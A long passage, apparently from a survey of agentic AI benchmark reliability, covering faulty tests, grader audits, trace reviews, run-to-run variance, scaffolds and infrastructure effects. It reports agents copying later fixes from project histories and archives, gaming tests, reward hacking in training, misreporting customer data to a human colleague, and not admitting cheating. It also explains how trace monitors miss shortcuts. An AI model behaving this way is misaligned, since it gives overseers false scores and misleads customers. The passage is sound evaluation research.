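| Tests check for features that the issue did not mention ("wide" tests) | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

Narrow tests require a particular implementation, and wide tests check behavior the issue didn't describe. Both are too strict, since they can reject a patch that does everything the issue requested. One task was to make Pylint, a program that checks code, read Python's type hints when drawing diagrams. The tests called a function named get_annotation, which the issue never mentioned, so a working patch with a different function name failed. In another task, the maintainers had fixed three faults in a mathematical function with one change. The agent was given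 a description of only one fault, but the tests covered all three.

OpenAI's method could find strict tests much more easily than lax ones, because models rarely fail a task repeatedly when its tests are lax. Yu and colleagues examined only patches that had passed, so their method was better at finding lax tests. The two audits together show that the benchmark rejected some correct solutions and accepted some incorrect ones, but neither measures the net effect on scores.

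The share of faulty tasks was also bound to be high in a set that a strong model often failed. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct work and never accepts wrong work. If an agent really completes 40% of the tasks, about 3% of its recorded failures are mistakes by the grader. If it completes 80%, the share is 17%, and if it completes 95%, it is 49%. The share rises because a stronger agent has fewer real failures, while the grader's error rate stays the same. A benchmark that works well enough for weak agents can therefore be a poor measure of the best ones.

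If no agent could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, barely above the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. One of them required a setting called edit_only in the web framework Django, which made it unfair to an agent that didn't know the original fix. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1, so the task tested its memory.

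OpenAI looked for more evidence of contamination by giving GPT-5 the answers and letting it question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details for some tasks. The OpenAI model wrote out one fix when given only the task number and part of the issue's title. OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the experiment shows that all three were contaminated but not how much this raised their scores.

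In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way from the history of real software projects.

### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, less than five months after making it. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

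An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then inspected each one, running tests and reading the code around the change, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. The engineers first judged each task on their own but could then read the automatic analysis, so the two results are not fully independent.

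Most of the faults were again overly strict tests or instructions that left out necessary details. This time OpenAI also counted tests that were too lax. The engineers judged lax tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. The difference shows that even experienced reviewers who can see the code can disagree about what a test should cover.

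Agents can pass some of the tasks that the engineers judged broken. The leading model's score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right about the 249 broken tasks, only 482 sound ones remain, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lax tests could account for about 69 of these. The rest must have had some other fault, which the model got past by making a lucky guess, inferring an unstated detail or remembering the original fix. The 34.1% is therefore not the amount by which the benchmark underestimates agents.

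*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* independently audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests required the exact class names the maintainers had used. That range is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' histories.

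OpenAI attributes many of these faults to how the tasks originated. Developers wrote the original issues and tests for one another, often after long discussions that an agent given only the issue does not see. The tests were meant to check one particular change. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

### Testing graders with known answers

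Zhang and colleagues wanted to build a system that writes new graders. To judge those graders, they needed official verdicts they could trust, so they submitted work of known quality to the graders of six benchmarks, including τ²-bench, and found faults in all six.

DeepSWE, which supplied some of the tasks in SWE-INTERACT, had the most carefully written tests of the six. Its designers wrote them by hand to accept any working solution. Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from each task's reference patch, and in 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete patch still got full marks. Some of the missing blocks may have mattered little to users, but passing the tests in those tasks does not show that an agent did all the work.

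Other graders missed much more obvious errors. Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, has a separate grading program for each task, and Zhang and colleagues confirmed faults in 27 of the 82 they examined. In one task, the agent must process a company's transactions. The grader compares five totals but never checks who made each purchase, so it gives full marks even if every transaction belongs to an "unknown customer". Another grader accepted an analysis of survival times after the auditors replaced the times with random numbers.

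Zhang and colleagues conclude that graders are more often too lenient than too strict. In Agents' Last Exam, 91 of the 158 suspected faults that survived a second review were lenient and 29 were strict. But the choice of tests probably contributed to the overall pattern, since some tests, such as submitting incomplete patches to DeepSWE, could reveal only leniency. The auditors also excluded 33 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks, mostly because the reference solution failed or produced no verdict on their computers. Some of those tasks may be broken, which would make agents' scores too low.

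The audit of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, tested for both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances. The same model judges all 500 tasks, and its instructions allow numbers to be off by up to 5%. The judge wrongly rejected the answer in 100 tasks when the auditors changed numbers by 4%, and wrongly accepted it in 40 tasks when they changed numbers by 6%. It also rejected 47 correct paraphrases and changed its verdict on 72 tasks when it received the same input twice.

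### Failed runs that were not failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs by agents that use computers and websites. The official graders had marked all 150 as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model separately reviewed every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed. Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%.

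| Benchmark | Failed runs | Correct work rejected | Broken task | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

The benchmarks had different kinds of errors. WebArena's grader failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where one agent searching for a restaurant encountered a broken search engine and then a CAPTCHA. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery.

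WorkArena, which checks records in business software, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, but that is too few to show that its grader is reliable. If 10% of its failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain no wrong verdicts about 8% of the time.

The overall figure also depends on the reviewer. Among the 104 runs that all four reviewers saw, the share judged to be wrongly failed ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% across reviewers. This set contained the hardest cases, so the disagreement would probably be smaller in an ordinary sample. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found only 8 cases of rejected correct work instead of 14.

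Some benchmarks have fewer false failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which uses automatically graded tasks to diagnose why agents fail, classified 940 failures and attributed 3.1% to the harness. Yet a manual check of 20 of its environments found a wrong expected value or an unclear output format in 6. Many tasks can have faults that rarely change the outcome, as with the faulty records in SWE-bench Verified.

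Every run in Dong and colleagues' sample had already failed, so their audit could find only errors that lowered scores. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports a similarly one-sided result for OSWorld. Its automatic checker accepted 28 runs that the official grader had failed, and the official grader was wrong in about 18 of them.

To estimate the net error, auditors need a sample of passes as well. Let p be the published score, f the share of failures that should be passes, and g the share of passes that should be failures. Leaving broken tasks aside, the corrected score is

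p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f

In Dong and colleagues' sample, graders rejected correct work in 10.7% of the failures. At that rate, an agent with a published score of 40% would have a corrected score of 46.4% if all the work that passed was correct. If 16% of its passes were for incorrect work, the two kinds of error would cancel out and the score would stay at 40%, and if 30% were, it would drop to 34.4%.

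## Evidence from run records

Regrading finished work can show whether the result is correct, but not how the agent reached it. An agent may produce a correct patch by diagnosing the bug or by copying the fix that the maintainers later published, and the patch will pass the tests either way. The trace usually shows which method the agent used, because it records the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the websites it visited.

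Traces also help explain failures. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collect cases in which agents failed because a tool was missing, their instructions conflicted or the model refused the task. They also read traces of 13 models on τ-bench's original airline tasks. They looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, had two language models reassess the verdicts, and checked the results by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average pass^5 (the share of tasks an agent completes on all five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%.

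These figures imply an average of 1.6% on the 25 faulty tasks, so dropping those tasks was bound to nearly double the result. The search for faults also began with tasks that agents failed, so the 40.0% may still include undeserved passes.

Traces can also expose a faulty scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that automated trace review found a major bug in a τ-bench scaffold, but only after the runs with it had finished. The paper removed that scaffold from its analysis.

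### An audit of 2,385 traces

In July 2026, Shao and colleagues published an audit of 2,385 traces from 15 benchmarks, using their three steps of expose, exploit and mislead. For each run, they kept the task description, the trace, the submitted work and the grader's output. Software first picked out events that might matter, such as an agent opening a file outside its working area. A judge model, usually GPT-5.5, then checked the events one at a time for separate evidence of each step.

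The judge could read more of the saved files but could not run code, search the web or regrade the work. It had to cite the exact event, file or line behind each finding, and software rejected citations to records that did not exist.

People had labelled 53 of the traces from Frontier Science, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific research tasks. The agent had copied from a source in 38 of them, worked out the answer in 12, and relied on memory in 3. The judge flagged 29 of the 38 runs with copying and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer. On 21 traces from another benchmark, the judge agreed with every human label.

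### The sorting network

The sorting task mentioned earlier, in which the agent submitted a published design, shows how the judge used this evidence. The agent had to design a sorting network for 16 inputs with as few comparators as possible. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators, each of which puts two values in order. A simple design needs 16 × 15/2 = 120 comparators. The task's materials cited a published design with 60 as optimal.

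The judge found evidence for all three steps. The task description made the answer recoverable, the submission matched the published network with no sign of a search in the trace, and the grader recorded a reward of 1.0. Shao and colleagues conclude that the score measured recovery of a known design, although the task was meant to measure search.

The trace does not show whether the agent could have found a good network by itself. Without a score for that, no one can calculate G, the difference between the scores with and without the shortcut. The agent may also have recalled the design from its training data. Shao and colleagues count this run as a shortcut, yet they put the three Frontier Science runs that relied on memory outside the scope of their test. They recommend using a new problem with no published solution, which would avoid the question.

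### What the percentages count

The audit's two highest figures are almost equal but measure different things.

| Benchmark | Traces | Share flagged | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 67.0% | Share of passing runs |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% | Share of tasks with a shortcut within reach, whether or not the agent used it |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 21.7% | Share of traces already picked out as suspicious |
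| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | 10.8% | Share of traces already picked out as suspicious |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 4.5% | Share of the audited traces |
| Five other sets | 820 | 0% | Four of the five are internal test suites |

The 494 Frontier Science traces are the passes from 960 runs by GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, so the judge flagged about a third of all runs. GPT-5.5 passed 283 of its 480 runs, or 59%. Only about 99 of those passes were not flagged, and counting only those would give a success rate of 21%. GPT-5.5's real ability could be higher than 21%, because it might have solved some of the flagged tasks without the source paper. It could also be lower, because the judge missed about a quarter of the copied answers in the labelled sample.

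AutoLab contains long research and engineering tasks, including the sorting network. Its 66.7% figure is much weaker evidence of how agents behave, since several agents ignored the shortcut and did the work. It is better evidence of how often designers leave shortcuts open.

These percentages are not rates for agentic benchmarks in general, because five of the sets contained only traces that had already looked suspicious and the researchers did not choose the benchmarks at random. The judge flagged 431 traces across the whole audit, or 18%, but 331 of them came from Frontier Science. Outside Frontier Science, it flagged 5% of traces.

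The score gaps need similar care. Shao and colleagues could calculate G in five cases:

| Case | G | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Empty submission to WildClawBench, a test of long everyday tasks | 1.00 | The same submission, rescored after a validity check |
| EdgeBench, flaw in the grading process | 0.859 | Scores reported by EdgeBench's developers |
| EdgeBench, answers inferred from the grader's feedback | 0.835 | Scores reported by EdgeBench's developers |
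| Constructed test of finding causes in data | 0.621 | The same task without the revealing order |
| Frontier Science | 0.447 | Runs that did not draw on the source paper |

All five are cases where someone had already found a working shortcut, so they show how large the distortion can be, but not how large it usually is. In the Frontier Science case, runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. Access to the paper was not randomly assigned, so part of that gap may have other causes.

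Government evaluators at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found far lower rates when they searched their past runs for successes that agents had obtained by cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that these made up at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, they found that agents succeeded by looking up later code in 0.1% of runs and by gaming the tests in 0.2%. These percentages are of all runs, including failures, and the models dated from 2025 or earlier. CAISI also found that unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

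Shetty and Jain (2025) found a much higher rate on GSO, a benchmark in which agents try to make software run faster. Up to 30% of a model's attempts were shortcuts that the correctness tests did not catch. The rate seems to depend heavily on which shortcuts each benchmark allows, so the rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to the rate on another.

### Successes that break the rules

An agent can also do the right task in an unacceptable way. τ-bench's grader misses many such cases. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5 read the traces of three models and check six conditions:

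- The agent's actions complied with the policy.
- It described the policy correctly.
- It had done what it said it had done.
- It reported prices, dates and other data accurately.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

They multiply the original result U, which is 0 or 1, by a 0 or 1 for each condition:

U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

One breach therefore turns a success into a failure.

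| Model | Shop: original → stricter score | Successes with a breach | Airline: original → stricter score | Successes with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 27% | 60% → 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 56% | 48% → 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 76% | 40% → 9% | 78% |

Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking in the shop on the original score but fell behind it on the stricter one.

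In one airline task, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded more compensation. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed an ordinary membership, but then transferred the case to a human colleague with a summary that described the customer as a Gold member. The run passed because the database had not changed, but a real colleague might have paid compensation because of that summary.

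Cao and colleagues checked all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged, and confirmed 94% to 95% of the flags for each model. This is good evidence that the flags were mostly right, but it doesn't show how many breaches GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, so its lower rate might partly reflect leniency.

The 27% to 78% range is the share of successful runs with at least one breach, whether or not the breach would have harmed a customer. Misquoting a rule counts as much as charging the wrong amount. In one flagged run, Mistral-Large-3 charged a customer $209 after agreeing on $69, while in others the agent only described a policy inaccurately. A company would probably want to weight these errors differently.

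Some of the flagged runs also reveal faults in τ-bench. One customer had a family emergency and wanted to cancel a ticket that did not qualify for cancellation. GPT-5 refused, as the policy required, and eventually offered a new booking, which the customer accepted. The simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got a turn to make the booking. If it had, the grader would have failed it, because the answer key allowed no change to the database. (GPT-5 did break one rule in this run, by trying to transfer the customer after an explicit refusal.)

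In 13 airline tasks where the customer presses for an exception to policy, Kirgis and colleagues found another difference that scores can hide. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

### A weekend jump at Poolside

Shortcuts can also distort a model's training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a case at Poolside, a company that develops coding models. Poolside was training its model Laguna M.1 by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Over one weekend, a training run's SWE-bench Pro score jumped by 20%, to about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models.

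Poolside suspected a shortcut because scores on other benchmarks had not risen in the same way. The traces showed the agent finding the maintainers' later fix in the project's history, which was still in the task files. Poolside removed that history, told the benchmark's developers, and found the same fault in several related benchmarks.

The team read more traces and found that agents were still looking for the fixes after the repair, first on a public code-hosting site and then in web archives and software package collections. Some of these searches failed. The team also found evidence of similar behaviour in other companies' agents.

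Adams and colleagues do not report a score after the repair or say whether the 20% means percentage points, so we cannot calculate G from this case. The team noticed the shortcut because the score rose suddenly on one benchmark alone. It would have been harder to spot if the score had climbed slowly.

### When looking something up is legitimate

An agent can search for existing work without taking a shortcut. In a Terminal-Bench task about reproducing an image-rendering program, an agent found a well-known small program on its author's website. The task drew on that program but did not copy it directly. Adams and colleagues do not consider this cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is a basic engineering skill.

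CAISI asks whether the information an agent used would be available in the situation the benchmark imitates. A programmer fixing a new bug can read documentation and study similar projects, but cannot copy a fix that does not exist yet. By this standard, a SWE-bench result is invalid if the agent copied the later fix, but reading a manual is acceptable.

The sorting network is a harder case. An engineer who needed one should look it up, so the agent's answer was a good response to the practical request, but it was poor evidence that the agent can search for new designs. Because the same run can support one claim about an agent and not another, designers have to decide which claim they want the score to support.

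Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark has to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, so evaluators need to know whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the task or the scaffold. This is their reply to people who see an unexpected route to success as a sign of ability. The reply is convincing when the agent copied a bug fix, because that fix won't be available for the next bug. It is less convincing when the agent will have the same source available in its actual work.

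### Keeping answers and graders out of reach

The most reliable remedy is to remove the answer from anywhere the agent can look, including project histories, configuration files and leftover solution files. Deciding whether to allow internet access is harder. Blocking all access would exclude a skill that users want, and Poolside had trouble blocking the code-hosting site because its own harness needed the site to install software. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre now runs coding evaluations entirely offline, but lets agents in its cybersecurity evaluations install software and visit a list of approved sites.

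Grading should happen outside the agent's environment, which the Agent-Eval Checklist covers in detail. In 19 of the 24 AutoLab tasks with an open shortcut, the cause was either hidden material the agent could read or a weakness in the grading process. Shao and colleagues recommend creating the test data and reference values only where the grader runs. Hidden tests give further protection if they check different values from the tests the agent can see, because a program written to fit the visible cases will then fail.

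The instructions should state all the rules evaluators intend to enforce, and no others. CAISI found that its CVE-Bench instructions were too broad in forbidding agents to look up any additional information about a weakness, since human researchers routinely study the program's source code. The instructions also omitted the requirement that the agent use the specified weakness to produce the required effect. The new version allows agents to consult the source code but not published analyses of the weakness, and it states the missing requirement.

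When Poolside added an instruction against copying solutions, copying became less common but did not stop. The test used a version of the model that was especially prone to shortcuts, so other models might comply more often. Stating the rule still lets evaluators fairly fail a run that breaks it, but they have to read the traces to enforce it.

### How far to trust automated reviewers

People cannot read every trace of a large evaluation, so most reviewers are now language models. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which three models review each trace. Each model receives the result of the run, the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating with examples. It then rates its confidence that the agent cheated from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages. The system reports cases with an average rating of at least 5. CAISI started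 with reviewers that flagged too much, then had people check the flags and refine the instructions. Including the intended solution made the models considerably more reliable.

Mohl and colleagues also used automatic scanners to find real faults in five widely used benchmarks. A person reading random traces would probably have missed some of these faults. But the scanners overlooked others, and their accuracy varied with the benchmark, the type of fault and the model.

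Human checks matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose agents cheat in 1% of 10,000 runs, and an automated reviewer catches 76% of those cases and wrongly flags 2% of honest runs. It will flag 76 real cases and 198 false ones, so only 28% of its flags will be right. Counting every flag as cheating would give a rate of 2.7%, nearly three times the true rate.

Some shortcuts leave little evidence for a reviewer to find. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) traced the values in agents' answers on Agents' Last Exam back to the commands, files or text they came from. They found no traceable computation behind 1 of 22 passes by Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 by GPT-5.6 Sol. They confirmed all 10 GPT-5.6 Sol cases by hand, though these findings do not prove an intention to cheat.

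They then planted correct answers in runs that had already been cleared. Their system caught 36 of the 38 planted answers that nothing in the run accounted for, but only 2 of the 45 that a program had written out. An agent could hide a made-up result from this check by passing it through code, so the reported rates may be too low.

Reviewers should rely mainly on the record of what an agent did, because the agent's own account is not dependable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

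Publishing traces lets other people check the reviewers' work. Outsiders used the public SWE-bench traces to work out how much access to later fixes had affected the leaderboard. CAISI learned from other evaluators' traces that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while its own agents had been online. The benchmark's documentation had not specified whether agents should have access. Traces can also reveal solutions, private data or trade secrets, so Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing sensitive material and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.

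## Repeated runs and changed test set-ups

Audits and trace reviews examine completed runs. An agent that attempts the same tasks again will probably get a slightly different score. The score can also change when evaluators run the model in a different scaffold, access it through a different provider or give the test computers more memory.

### pass@k and pass^k

Even at a temperature of zero, a tiny difference early in a run can decide the result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two such runs of Qwen3-32B on a SWE-bench issue in Django. Both began with the same 93 tokens (word fragments), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked in a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the issue.

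Two measures describe how an agent's results vary across repeated runs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. pass@k suits work that someone can check, such as code with good tests, because the user can throw away the failures. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench because a customer-service agent has to get the same kind of request right every time.

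To estimate them, evaluators run each task n times and count the successes, c. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, they average these quantities over all tasks:

- pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)
- pass^k: C(c, k)/C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs and k is 3, four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. Every set contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 51% for pass^3, but this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average. The formulas need at least k runs of each task. When k is 1, both give the ordinary success rate.

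An agent's average success rate does not determine its pass^k. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, and another always succeeds on half of the tasks and has an 80% chance on the rest. Both average 90%, but their chances of eight successes in a row differ:

- 90% on every task: 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%
- 100% on half and 80% on half: (1 + 0.8⁸)/2 ≈ 58%

In Yao and colleagues' original experiments, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 2% (0.61⁸) on all eight. GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded reliably on a fair number of tasks and inconsistently or never on others.

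An agent's reported score can depend heavily on the measure used. Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview, a small coding model, ten times on SWE-bench Verified. In one scaffold, it solved an average of 34.4% of tasks in a single run. Its pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five runs, was 52.9%, and its pass^5, the share solved in all five, was 15.5%.

### How consistent current agents are

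*EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about how land has changed over four decades of satellite images. It reports how many of three runs each model got right on 226 questions, which is enough to calculate all three measures.

| Model | Average single run | Right at least once (pass@3) | Right all three times (pass^3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.8% | 91.2% | 85.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
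| DeepSeek Flash | 80.7% | 89.8% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62.1% | 77.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.4% | 62.8% | 18.6% |

GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash score almost the same on a single run. With three runs, DeepSeek Flash scores five points higher if the user can recognise the best answer, but nine points lower if all three answers must be right.

The best models are quite consistent on these questions, but long programming tasks are harder. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), seven models attempted expert-written tasks, with five runs for each combination of model and task. Only 26 of the 699 combinations earned full credit on every run. The benchmark gives partial credit, so some of the others may have earned only partial credit every time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 between runs, even though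 the software started in the same state each time. The benchmark's designers chose that case as an illustration, so it is probably extreme.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants of a question, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

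That drop is larger than it would be on a random set of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues selected for inconsistency by building each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in testing. The questions also involve no tools or further messages, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The result is good evidence that a high single-try score can hide unreliability, but it gives no estimate of how unreliable agents are.

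Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, found that two years of large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, based on 15 models and two agentic benchmarks. Their overall score covers more than repeated success. It also includes whether an agent takes similar steps each time, copes with reworded instructions and failing tools, and knows when it is likely to be wrong. Their measure of consistent results is the average over tasks of

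(2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. The measure is 1 for a task the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for one it passes half the time. An agent that fails everything is therefore perfectly consistent. Users can at least plan around such an agent, but the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. It is also too high when there are few runs. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

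Conversations add another source of variation, as Laban and Hayashi showed with their split questions. On a multi-turn benchmark, pass^k therefore depends on how consistent both the agent and the simulated user are.

### Scaffolds

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It considers the scaffold the most important part of an agentic benchmark's set-up, especially for weaker models.

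Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, asked whether a new scaffold changes results more than simply running the old one again. They tested seven models in three coding scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, these were the median shares of tasks whose result changed:

- same model and scaffold, run again: 13%
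- same model, different scaffold: 13%
- different model, same scaffold: 26%

No scaffold was best for all the models. With Claude Opus 5.5, all three scaffolds scored within about two points of one another on 391 easier tasks.

A single run can suggest an effect that isn't there. In Liu and Han's first run of 445 tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In their second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. When both runs were combined, no difference was significant.

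Some scaffold effects were real but applied only to particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other scaffolds, probably because it does not ask the model to continue when a reply reaches its length limit. Replies reached the limit in 34 runs, and 33 of those runs failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent.

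These results are compatible with Epoch AI's. Its figures of 11 and 15 points are the largest differences it found for two older models, so they show how much a scaffold can matter, not its usual effect. Evaluators should not use either figure to correct another model's score.

A scaffold can also look weak because it is poorly connected to the benchmark. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) ran Kimi-K3 in five scaffolds and found that several started SWE-bench Verified tasks in the wrong Python environment, which caused errors and repeated attempts. Liu and Han cite a scaffold that scored 19.1% with minimal connecting software and 73.4% with a full version.

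### Providers

Many evaluators access a model through a company that hosts it, and Epoch AI found that hosting faults were the largest source of errors in its evaluations. It tested several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Some providers refused requests when there were too many, and others returned empty or shortened replies. One ignored the setting for how much a model should reason, so the model performed the same on low, medium and high.

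The way the evaluator's software communicates with the model can also affect its score. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own programming interface and the standard one.

Nearly all of these faults make a model look weaker than it is. They were more common with a newly released model than with established ones, so the first independent scores for a new open model are especially likely to be too low. Running the model through its developer's service gives a useful reference, although evaluators with private tasks may not want to send them to the developer.

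### Memory and time

A coding agent's success rate also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes tests of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. The strictest level gave each task exactly the recommended memory and processing power, and stopped it as soon as it went over. The success rate was six percentage points higher at the most generous level, which had no limit, than at the strictest.

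Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost four points, as the agent could now use methods that needed a lot of memory.

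In one task, the agent has to fit a statistical model. Under a strict memory limit, some agents run out of memory before they write any code, because they start by installing a large set of data-science tools. Others write the calculation themselves and succeed. Either a strict or a generous limit can make a fair test, but they measure different abilities, since a strict limit favours agents that use little memory and a generous one favours agents that make good use of memory-intensive tools.

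The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responded more slowly when demand was high, but it did not measure this. It advises readers to be sceptical of differences under three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

### An audit of two leaderboards

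The harness can introduce its own errors after a benchmark is published. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) recalculated published results from two carefully maintained leaderboards, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and the τ²-bench leaderboard, without running any agents.

HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks in two scaffolds, one written for the benchmark and a general-purpose one called the Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution uses the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower. A general scaffold seemed to do much worse than a specialised one.

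τ-bench had graded 98% of the specialised scaffold's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's. It grades a conversation only when the agent hands the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a signal to stop. The Generalist usually sent a closing message and quit before either happened, and HAL counted these ungraded conversations as failures. When Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied the original grading rule to every conversation, the Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap between the two scaffolds disappeared.

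This correction makes the comparison fairer, but 43% is not a sound measure of the Generalist's ability. Most of the gain came from tasks that require no database change, which an idle agent also passes. On tasks that do require a change, the success rate rose only from 28% to 33%. The missing grades may also help explain why so many entries on HAL's airline leaderboard scored below an idle agent. HAL may have recorded failures for some of those agents in conversations where they broke no rules.

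Liu also found that HAL's software logged some model calls twice, once for the call itself and once for the program around it, and counted both in the total. The reported usage was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. Because the error affected only some runs, it changes which agents seem to be good value.

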